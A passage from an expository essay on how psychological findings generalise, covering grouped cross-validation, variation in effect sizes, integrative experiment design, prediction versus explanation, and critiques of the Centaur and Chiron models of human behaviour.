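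Varying the materials is one way to make a prediction riskier. If a false theory has an even chance of correctly predicting the direction of the effect for one video, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so for all ten independently chosen videos. Lakens would value such a study because it is a severe test, and Yarkoni would value it because it samples more of what the claim covers.

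## What to hold out: people, stimuli, studies

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random rows of a data set, so it tests new cases of the same kind. A stimulus, task or site that never varies is the same in every training and test set. For example, participants in all 31 laboratories that repeated the verbal overshadowing experiment watched the same video of the same robber. Cross-validating their results would not have shown whether the effect holds for other faces.

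We can therefore restate Yarkoni's objection to leaving out the variance between stimuli in terms of prediction. A researcher with several stimuli can fit a model to the data from all but one, then predict the results for the one left out. The error will include any effects peculiar to that stimulus. A random split of the data would let the model learn those effects from the training set.

### Splitting eight scores in different ways

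Suppose two studies measure the Stroop effect, in milliseconds, for individual people and words. Each study has its own two people and two words.

| | "red" | "green" | "blue" | "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Ana | 71 | 57 | | |
| Study 1, Ben | 61 | 51 | | |
| Study 2, Cleo | | | 51 | 37 |
| Study 2, Dev | | | 41 | 31 |

The model adds the study's average, the person's deviation from it and the word's deviation from it. Its prediction for each of the eight scores is off by 1 millisecond when it is fitted to all of them.

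If the researcher removes only Ana's score for "red", the model can still use her 57 for "green" and the fact that Ben's effect was 10 milliseconds larger for "red". It predicts 67 and misses by 4. If the researcher removes all of Ana's scores, the model has only Ben's to use, so it predicts 61 and 51 and misses by 10 and 6. If the researcher removes "red", the model has to predict each person's score from "green", with errors of 14 and 10. If the researcher removes all of Study 1, the best available prediction for each of its four scores is 40, the average of Study 2.

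Repeating each procedure across the whole table gives these results. R-squared here compares the model with always guessing 50, the mean of all eight scores, which gives a mean squared error of 153.

| Held out | Mean squared error | R-squared | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.99 | None |
| One score | 16 | 0.90 | These people with these words |
| One person | 68 | 0.56 | New people, same words and study |
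| One word | 148 | 0.03 | New words, same people and study |
| A person and a word together | 208 | −0.36 | New people and new words, same study |
| One study | 453 | −1.96 | A new study with its own people and words |

(The last figure would be 0 if the baseline were the training mean, because the model then has nothing better to offer than that mean.)

An R-squared of 0.90 is a fair estimate of how well the model would fill in a missing score for Ana, but not of how well it would predict the Stroop effect in a third laboratory. Testing on new people and new words separately is not enough to support a claim about both, because a new person reading a new word brings two unknown deviations at once. Words matter more than people in this table only because the invented scores vary more between words than between people.

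### Grouped and blocked validation

When data are grouped by person, stimulus or study, random splits overestimate how well a model will predict new groups. Rows from the same group share peculiarities, and nearly every test row has others from its group in the training data, so the model's score partly reflects what it learned from those rows. This is why the EEG model that Racz and Csukly tested looked far more accurate when they split recordings by segment than when they split by person.

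Suppose groups differ from one another with variance τ², and a researcher predicts the result for a new group from the average of G others, all measured precisely. The expected squared error is

$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

The 1 is the new group's own deviation and the 1/G is the error in the average. Collecting more rows from the same groups reduces neither. But if some of the new group's rows are already in the training data, the model can estimate the deviation, and most of this error disappears from the score.

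Grouped cross-validation works like k-fold cross-validation, except that the researcher labels each row by person, stimulus or study, depending on which the claim should generalise across, and keeps all rows with the same label in the same fold. When each fold contains a single group, the method is called leave-one-group-out. Any tuning within the training data should also hold out whole groups, or the researcher will choose settings that suit groups the model was trained on. Blocked cross-validation applies the same idea to data ordered in time. Someone's mood today resembles their mood yesterday, so a researcher predicting future mood holds out whole weeks, and may also drop the days on either side from the training data.

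The main drawback of holding out whole studies is that the error estimate is less precise. Five studies give only five groups to test on, however many thousands of people took part. If the differences between studies are normally distributed and each study is large, the standard error of the leave-one-group-out error is √(2/(G − 1)) times its true value, where G is the number of studies. That is 71% for five studies, 32% for 20 and 20% for 50. Each fit also leaves out a whole study, and when there are few studies, that one may include the only teenagers or the only patients on a particular drug. The method cannot be used when there is only one group, as with the robbery video.

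Even leave-one-study-out uses studies that somebody chose to pool, often because they were similar. Testing a finished model on a separate study, which medical researchers call external validation, is more demanding if another team designed that study for its own purposes. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) note in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* that researchers rarely do external validation for psychiatric treatments.

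### Predicting who recovers from schizophrenia

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) shows how far scores can fall between these tests. It used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients whose symptoms doctors had measured at the start and after four weeks. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. The researchers used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether each patient would meet a standard definition of remission.

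They used an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions it correctly identified. Chance performance is 0.5.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients used to fit the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Tenfold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
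| Model from one trial applied to another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Model from four trials applied to the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance performance outside it, but the high accuracy is the in-sample figure, 0.72. Most of the fall is the drop to 0.60, which is due to ordinary overfitting. Random splits could not have revealed the further drop to 0.54. Some of this second drop may also be due to overfitting, because the researchers used cross-validation to choose the best of 400 penalty settings and then reported its cross-validated score. This bias is probably small, since neighbouring settings give similar models.

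Chekroud and colleagues offer several explanations for why prediction failed between trials. The patients may have differed too much, or the trials may not have recorded the information that matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Outcomes may also depend on how a trial recruited and treated its patients. These features are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model built on that trial cannot use them as predictors, which was also the difficulty with the robbery video. The drug company Janssen funded all five trials, and they used the same symptom scale, so ordinary clinics would probably differ from one another more than these trials did.

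Other studies of schizophrenia have had better results. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that a model with 33 informative predictors generalised from a training set of only 384 patients. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the model did not generalise even with 1,414 patients. This suggests that 217 predictors may have been too many for trials of 99 to 481 people, and that better modelling could recover some of the lost accuracy.

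*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models that predict remission after three months, built on data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy was between 62% and 69% within the two groups, and it barely fell, to between 63.5% and 65.7%, when models built on one group predicted outcomes in the other. Two groups are too few to show that the models would work in most clinics, but they do show that models don't always fail across studies. Researchers have to measure the loss in accuracy for each kind of prediction.

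### How much effects vary

The same is true of experimental effects. Yarkoni had to assume how much verbal overshadowing varies between videos, but other researchers have measured such variation by changing one part of an experiment at a time.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, collected 86 estimates of this kind, mostly from psychology. They separated variation between populations, between study designs and between ways of analysing the data. Their measure compares the variance of true effects across studies, τ², with the sampling variance of a single study, σ²:

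$$H=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

H is the number a study's standard error must be multiplied by to allow for variation in the effect. It is 1 if the effect never varies.

| What varied | Estimates | Median H | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 |

The population estimates come from projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiment. The estimated variation between laboratories was zero for 19 of the 70 effects, and H was above 2 for only four. This counts against the strongest form of Yarkoni's fourth premise, that effects vary a good deal with every feature researchers leave out of their models. In these projects, a result from one laboratory was usually a good guide to the result in another.

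The design estimates support the premise, but there are only eleven, from two projects. In one, as Holzmeister and colleagues describe it, Landy and colleagues tested each of five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit attitudes with 12 or 13 experiments designed by separate teams. In the other, *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned participants to 45 designs testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, so differences between participants could not explain differences between results. Even when the researchers analysed every design in the same way, the results varied about 3.7 times as much as sampling error would predict.

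H can mislead because it depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the true effects vary. The median standard deviation of true effects was 0.23 across designs and 0.06 across populations, in units of the standard deviation of the outcome. A standard deviation of 0.23 gives an H of about 1.5 with 50 people in each of two groups, but about 5.2 with 1,000 in each, because larger studies have less sampling error. Comparing the standard deviations directly avoids this problem, and true effects still vary roughly four times as much across designs as across populations.

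Populations may look unimportant partly because the laboratories sampled similar ones. Most tested university students in Western countries, and many of the effects they studied were close to zero, so there was little that could vary between populations. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that any estimate of how much populations matter depends on which ones researchers include. Although the low median is good evidence about generalising from one student sample to another, it is weak evidence about generalising from students to pensioners.

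The estimates for analysis are the least secure. They come from projects in which several analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data, so their results were not independent. Removing two outliers reduced the largest H from 12.69 to 2.72.

Even an H of 2 would make significant results much less reliable. Suppose 30% of tested hypotheses are true, and each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. With no variation between studies, a significant result is correct 88.5% of the time. If H is 2, Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that a significant result correctly describes the average effect only 49% of the time. Large replication projects have mostly varied the laboratory and kept the design the same, although on this evidence the design is the greater source of uncertainty.

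### Thousands of small experiments

Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, investigated which parts of a design matter by choosing most of the details of an experiment at random. They repeated a study by Reuss and colleagues in which people clicked on the centre of a target. Just before the target appeared, a letter signalled whether to favour speed or accuracy. Sometimes symbols shown immediately before and after the letter masked it. The original study had found that the letter still influenced people who could not consciously see it.

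Six laboratories tested 346 people, each of whom completed 14 blocks of trials. At the start of every block, a computer drew new colours, contrasts, symbols and timings, which made up to 4,844 small experiments. On average, a masked instruction to be accurate brought clicks 3.36 millimetres closer to the centre than a masked instruction to be fast. But the standard deviation of the effect across the small experiments was 6.46 millimetres, nearly twice the average. (Some of that spread reflects differences between people, since each small experiment had only one participant.)

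Baribault and colleagues then estimated the variation due to each feature separately, as a fraction of the average effect. They suggest treating an effect as robust to a feature if that fraction is below about a quarter or a third.

| Feature | Variation as a fraction of the average effect |
|---|---|
| Symbols in the mask | 0.06 |
| Colours | 0.10–0.13 |
| Contrasts | 0.21–0.22 |
| Laboratory | 0.36 |
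| Durations of the masks | 0.42–0.69 |
| Duration of the masked letter | 0.90 |
| Blank interval | 0.93 |

The choice of symbols mattered little, but the timing could make the effect vanish. The reason became clear from a second task, in which people tried to identify the masked letter under the same settings. The letter influenced their clicks only in settings where they could identify it at least 68% of the time. When it was truly invisible, the data favoured no effect.

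The average of 3.36 millimetres therefore combined settings in which people could see the letter with settings in which they could not. Reporting only this average from a random-effects model, with a suitably wide interval, would have hidden the main finding. This supports the commentators who told Yarkoni that variation is something to explain. It also supports Yarkoni, because nobody could have found the explanation in an experiment with one fixed timing.

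### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, want to make this kind of study routine. They complain that psychologists usually vary one or two features and fix the rest arbitrarily, so that nobody can tell why two experiments on the same question disagree. Their alternative, integrative experiment design, has three stages:

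1. List every feature in which experiments on a question might differ, such as group size, time limit, payment and type of participant. Each possible experiment is then a point in a "design space" with one dimension per feature.
2. Run a sample of experiments from across the space.
3. Fit a model that predicts an experiment's result from its features, and test it on new experiments from the space.

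Researchers have to sample because the number of possible experiments grows so fast with the number of features. Eight yes-or-no features give 256 experiments, and 20 give more than a million. Researchers can choose experiments at random or use active learning, where they use the current model to help select the experiments likely to be most informative. Almaatouq and colleagues treat the masked-letter study, which by their count varied 16 features, as an early step in this direction.

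Public goods games provide a fuller example. Players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, which is multiplied and divided equally among them, and in some versions they can also pay to punish one another. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They sampled 320 conditions, half with punishment and half without, and fitted an elastic net to the results. They then ran 20 new pairs of conditions, each pair differing only in whether punishment was available. In all, 7,100 people took part.

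In the new experiments, the model predicted how efficiently groups would earn money when punishment was available, with an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.53. The average forecast of 53 academics scored 0.02. Each held-out experiment had a new combination of features, so the test was much harder than predicting results for more players in the same games.

The model also received each group's efficiency in the matching game without punishment, and simply copying that number might have beaten the baseline. The R-squared of 0.53 for earnings under punishment therefore doesn't show how well the model predicted the effect of punishment. Twenty experiments is also a small sample. The 95% interval for the model's advantage over the academics in typical error ran from slightly below zero to 3.71 points, compared with a typical error of 4.52 for the model itself.

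The main objection to this approach is that researchers cannot draw up the list of features without a theory to guide them. In a commentary published with the proposal, Paul Smaldino argues that every theory divides a social situation into parts in its own way, and that without a theory the result may be only a "resource-intensive veneer of thoroughness". Gollwitzer and Prager (2024), in *Getting lost in an infinite design space is no solution*, also doubt that mapping such a space would solve the problem. Lakens and colleagues similarly argued against Yarkoni that nobody can list all the ways to measure memory.

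Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the first list does not have to be right. If two experiments with identical coordinates give different results, the list must lack a feature that matters, and features that never improve the predictions can be dropped. This is a reasonable way to correct a list, but it can reveal a missing feature only if that feature varies between experiments. If every experiment takes place online with the same software, comparing their results cannot show whether the software matters. In another commentary, Catherine Shea and Anita Woolley warn that uniform methods could hide limits on generalisability in this way.

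Choosing test experiments at random has the same limitation as choosing test rows at random. The 20 new games came from the same design space as the games used to build the model, so they were only new cases of the same kind. Alsobay and colleagues say that their result is probably optimistic because they kept the population constant. A harder test would hold out a whole region of the design space, for example by building the model on games of up to 20 rounds and predicting longer ones, or would run the same games with players from a population not used to build the model.

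## Whether a model that predicts well explains

Even a model that passed those harder tests could be wrong about why people behave as they do. Yarkoni and Westfall define explaining behaviour as accurately describing its causes, and predicting it as accurately forecasting behaviour not yet observed. They say psychologists rarely separate the two because they assume the model closest to the real causes will also forecast best, an assumption that can fail in ordinary regression.

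### How leaving out a real cause can improve prediction

Suppose that two uncorrelated factors, x and z, both affect an outcome:

$$y = a + bx + cz + e$$

Both are standardised to have a variance of 1, and the noise e has variance σ². A researcher with data on n people can estimate all the coefficients or leave z out. Leaving it out makes every prediction wrong by cz, which adds c² to the expected squared error on new people. Keeping it means estimating c from the sample, and the error in that estimate adds about σ²/n. The false model therefore predicts better when

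$$c^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a noise variance of 1 and 50 people, this means any effect below about 0.14. An effect of that size accounts for about 2% of the variance in the outcome and would be statistically significant in only about 17% of studies of 50 people. The true equation would still predict best if the researcher knew its coefficients. With 5,000 people the threshold falls to 0.014, so the conflict matters mainly in small studies and in models with many weak causes.

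Larger effects can fall below the threshold when causes are correlated. If x and z correlate at r, x can stand in for much of z, and the left side of the inequality becomes c²(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, the threshold for c rises to 0.32.

For example, suppose children's vocabulary depends on how much they read, with a coefficient of 0.3, and not at all on how many books their family owns. Reading and books have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise variance is again 1.

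| Predictors in the model | Expected squared error, 50 children | Expected squared error, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.060 | 1.017 |
| Books and reading | 1.064 | 1.000 |
| Reading | 1.042 | 1.000 |

The model with only books contains no cause of vocabulary, yet with 50 children it predicts slightly better than the model that contains both. Its coefficient for books will be about 0.27. Even with unlimited data, its error is only 1.7% larger than the smallest possible, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to doubt the model.

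### The case for putting prediction first

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. In one, researchers assume that a particular kind of equation produced the data and interpret its coefficients. In the other, they treat whatever produced the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought that statisticians relied far too heavily on assumed equations and often drew conclusions about the equation instead of the world. In 2010 the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that researchers often conflate explanation and prediction, although the choice between them affects every step of an analysis.

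Yarkoni and Westfall applied this to psychology, arguing that many research programmes have produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. They still value explanation, which they credit with putting people on the moon and controlling diseases. But they warn that behaviour may be too complicated for any model that people can understand. Psychologists would then have to choose between complex models that predict accurately and elegant ones that don't, and nobody can know in advance which topics will force this choice. They therefore argue that in many cases researchers should aim for prediction first, and that better explanations may follow.

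The argument is strongest against theories that nobody has tested on new data, and weaker against a well-run experiment. Random assignment can show that reading improves vocabulary even if reading explains too little of the variance to predict any one child's score accurately.

A researcher who takes the advice also has to avoid reading explanations into the resulting model. Del Giudice warns in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that this mistake has become common in scientific uses of machine learning. Models built for prediction are often deliberately biased to prevent overfitting, or too complex to interpret. Different models trained on the same data can also predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

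In the vocabulary example, a lasso with a penalty heavy enough to leave one predictor would keep books instead of reading in about a third of samples of 50 children. Ridge regression would usually divide the weight between them. Three researchers could therefore publish models of similar accuracy, with one naming reading as the cause, another books and the third both.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

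*Where Predictive Modeling Goes Astray*, a generally favourable response to Yarkoni and Westfall, points out that "prediction" has two meanings. An observer who never acts wants to know what will happen next, while a decision-maker wants to know what will happen if they change something. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these "see" and "do".

A school can use the number of books at home to find children with small vocabularies even if books have no effect on vocabulary, but a charity deciding whether to give books away needs to know whether they have one. The model implies that raising a family's collection by one standard deviation will raise the child's score by 0.27, when the true effect is zero. Held-out data from more families would not reveal the mistake, because the children with more books read more in those families too.

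In 2021 Hofman and colleagues proposed a scheme for combining explanation and prediction in the social sciences. They sort research by whether it focuses on particular effects or on predicting outcomes, and by whether conditions stay the same or change.

| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change, or someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Particular effects | Descriptive modelling | Explanatory modelling |
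| Predicted outcomes | Predictive modelling | Integrative modelling |

A descriptive study would report how children's vocabulary varies with book ownership, and an explanatory one would test whether giving families books changes children's vocabulary. A predictive study would forecast the vocabulary scores of other children in the same population. An integrative study would forecast children's scores after a book-giving programme in a new town, then check the forecasts against the actual scores.

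Hofman and colleagues want more integrative research, and they ask researchers to state which kind of claim they are making. Their scheme provides a test that the books-only model would fail. The standard is demanding, because knowing a programme's average effect is not enough to forecast individual outcomes under that programme. The experiments on public goods games come close to meeting it, because the researchers themselves changed the rules and predicted the results of new combinations of rules.

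### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are, belongs in the predictive cell of that table. In the challenge, 160 teams used data on several thousand American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back part of the data for the final test.

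No team predicted any of the outcomes well. The best out-of-sample R-squared was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. The teams could use nearly 13,000 variables, but the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four predictors, three describing the mother and one measuring the outcome, or a close proxy, at age nine.

The low scores are good evidence against claims to forecast such outcomes accurately from similar data. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, note that researchers and companies have made many optimistic claims of this sort, about everything from crimes to earthquakes. Concluding that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable is a much larger step. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that it requires ruling out other explanations for the low scores, such as too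 small a sample or important unmeasured features.

The sample was probably large enough for the benchmark, which had only four predictors. But its size may well have limited the performance of the models with thousands of predictors, as Tipton's analysis suggested for the smartphone study.

Having many teams does not make up for unmeasured features either, because all 160 worked from the same records. If those records omitted something important, such as a teacher's influence, every team lacked that information.

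Social scientists can understand the causes of an outcome and still predict it poorly. Losing a job might double a family's risk of eviction and still leave most evictions unpredicted, because few families lose a job in a given year and most of those that do keep their homes. But a researcher who claims to understand how children's lives unfold, and not just some of the influences on them, has to reconcile that claim with these results.

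### Centaur

Accurate prediction raises the opposite difficulty. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained added parameters equal to 0.15% of that number on Psych-101. This collection contains written transcripts of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, covering gambling, memory, categorisation and other tasks.

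Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The score is the negative log-likelihood of people's actual choices, averaged over choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

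| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

On the new participants, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

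The tests in the other rows use new kinds of case, though to different degrees. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a task whose structure was already in the training data. The task with three options extended one that had two, and the cognitive model did little better on it than guessing, which would score 1.10. Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning tasks, so the logical reasoning test was much harder, but the researchers had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur on it.

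Centaur therefore passed tests that most psychological models never undergo. Binz and colleagues call such a model a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and leave translating it into a theory to future research. The critics dispute whether it is a step towards such a theory.

### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

When Centaur predicts a choice, it receives the instructions, everything the participant has seen so far and all their earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so the earlier choices alone can help predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models on some tasks when the task description was missing. It did worse on other tasks when the choice history was missing.

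Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best, changing the input in three ways. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the sequence of choices was left. When the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer J, Centaur kept predicting what people had actually done and again beat the cognitive models on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

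The result for the misleading instruction is less damaging than it sounds, because the transcript still showed a participant repeatedly pressing other keys, and anyone trying to predict that participant would sensibly ignore the instruction too. The choices-only result is more damaging, but a choice history also contains information about the task. Someone who keeps returning to one slot machine probably does so because it pays. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the full transcript in every comparison, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. Their results establish that a model can beat a cognitive model without understanding the task, which weakens the main evidence that Binz and colleagues offered.

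In August 2026 Oh and Gobet, in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on many more experiments. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments, using eight of the models. Their measure of retained information is

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

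where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and ln k is the score for guessing among k options. R is 1 if the change costs nothing and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing.

| Transcript | Retained information |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Choice history and a list of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But without the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice, the models predicted worse than chance. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This affected predictions in a task where each question depended on the previous answer, but hardly at all in a task where the trials were independent.

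These results count strongly against the idea that such models rely only on past choices. They don't show how well past choices alone could predict the next one. A model can always score 0 by giving every option the same probability, so a negative score means that it gave high probability to options people didn't choose, probably because the altered transcripts were unlike those it was trained on. A model trained on choice histories alone might do considerably better. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, not Centaur, so Centaur may behave differently.

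### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

A model can predict each choice well and still not behave like a person. Suppose that two slot machines occasionally swap which one pays more, and that people usually stay with one machine but switch after a run of losses. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice might be right 90% of the time, because it is given the person's real last choice before each prediction. If it had to generate the choices itself, it would choose the same machine every time and never produce the switches that the experiment was designed to study.

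Binz and colleagues recognised that simulation is the stronger test, and ran it on three tasks. One measures how people balance exploring with collecting rewards. Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored about as much. In another, people predicted the choices of either a human or an artificial player. Like people, Centaur predicted the human's choices well (64% correct) and the artificial player's badly (35%).

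Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicted choices in the exploration task about as well as a specialised model, but did not reproduce how people change their behaviour depending on how many choices remain. They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In this test, people must discover a sorting rule and then notice when it changes. A specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation, and Centaur kept following old rules much more often than people do.

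Similar behaviour can also come from different processes. In the spaceship task, some people plan by remembering which ship usually reaches which planet, while others repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur's simulations show both patterns in about the same proportions as human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for using planning to evaluate the ships. Centaur might have learned an implicit one, but researchers would have to study its internal workings to find out.

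Binz and colleagues found that the model's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better after training on Psych-101 than before. For people reading sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007. This too is a predictive result, and an internal state can correlate with brain activity without being part of the same process.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in the team's tests. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that it could recall far more digits than people can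 and respond at superhuman speed.

A theory that memory has limited capacity predicts that people will fail on any sufficiently long list, including lengths nobody has tested. Centaur learned from people's answers to lists of ordinary length, and nothing in its training required the same limit to apply to longer ones. Kepler's law and the quartic fitted to the planets differed in the same way. Bowers and colleagues also argue that a model that behaved correctly in all these tests would still not explain why people behave as they do.

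### Smaller models and newer experiments

Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly affected how well models predicted new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. Their eight main models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, differed by only 0.028 in average negative log-likelihood. The smallest matched a reproduction of Centaur when it had enough trainable parameters.

They then used 18 experiments from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which is 3.5 times as large. On these new experiments, the same eight models differed by 0.244, and the larger ones did clearly better. All 14 trained models had beaten the best untrained one on Psych-101, but only three did so on the new experiments. That untrained model was one of the largest, so this does not mean that training made most models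 worse. A psychologist who saw only the results for new participants would have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* also reports that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant consistently makes it worse at predicting people's behaviour. Researchers therefore have a reason to start from models without this training, as Oh and Gobet did.

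A newer model called Chiron is designed to predict individuals and the average results of experiments, and to measure psychological traits. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested it on people, subject areas and studies excluded from its training. Across 29 areas, it predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. It also correctly predicted the direction of 38 of 42 effects in held-out experiments.

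Chiron's average error in predicting the size of 25 effects was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general-purpose models. This comparison makes Chiron look better than it is, since most effects in psychology are well below one standard deviation, and guessing zero every time would probably have beaten every general-purpose model. An error of 0.22 is also as large as many of the effects that psychologists study. Chiron links its predictions to familiar traits such as anxiety, but it learned those links from correlations and published averages, so they don't show what would happen if someone's anxiety changed.

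### Using a predictive model to find an explanation

Oh and Gobet regard models like Centaur as estimates of a noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could make given how erratic people are. If an understandable theory predicts much worse than such a model, then behaviour contains some regularity that the theory has missed. In an example from the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible description of participants' strategy, in which they chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties.

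This strategy, written as an equation, had an AIC of 182, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the equation had not. In these choices, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. An equation that weighted the two considerations together, instead of using one only to break ties, had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, in a form that a psychologist can interpret.

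This is a good answer to the objection that psychologists learn nothing from accurate black boxes, but it is only one example. The researchers also appear to have scored the final equation on the same choices they had used to develop it, and AIC does not correct for that.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, dealt with this problem by collecting new data. Their system, AutoCog, uses language models to run a full cycle of research on the same kind of product choice. It starts with two rival theories written as short programs, designs an experiment on which their predictions differ, and recruits participants online. It then revises or replaces the weaker theory and repeats the cycle. It compares theories by simulating behaviour from them, so a theory cannot succeed just by copying each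 participant's last choice.

In one run of five cycles with 250 participants, the best theory's error fell from 0.093 to about 0.01. Under that theory, people distort the experts' stated reliabilities, with some treating all experts as nearly equal and others listening almost entirely to the best one. A run with numerical ratings produced the new idea that each extra point in a rating matters less than the one before. The researchers derived predictions from this idea, preregistered them and confirmed them with new participants.

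The researchers controlled the ratings that people saw, so the results are also evidence about what happens when someone changes those ratings. This brings them closer to an explanation than Centaur's scores on held-out data. People may still reach the same choices by some other mental process.

### Scoring a theory by what it rules out

Held-out accuracy is also limited as evidence for a theory because researchers usually fit the theory's parameters to training data before testing it, so a flexible theory can predict well whatever people happened to do. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (November 2026), Einsiedler proposed scoring theories by what they rule out as well as by how well they predict.

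The proposal builds on two measures by Fudenberg and colleagues. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves on new data:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}-\text{lowest possible error}}$$

Restrictiveness is how badly the model fits made-up behaviour, so a very flexible model scores low.

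The five-point example shows why both measures are useful. For a new measurement at x = 1.5, the expected squared errors were 2.55 for the mean, 0.36 for the line and 0.65 for the polynomial, and the minimum possible, because of noise, is 0.25. Completeness is therefore 0.95 for the line and 0.83 for the polynomial, so the polynomial does fairly well on that measure. The two models differ more in restrictiveness. If the five outcomes were random numbers, the line would on average leave 75% of the mean's squared error unexplained and the polynomial would leave none, so on this simple version of the measure, restrictiveness is 0.75 for the line and 0 for the polynomial.

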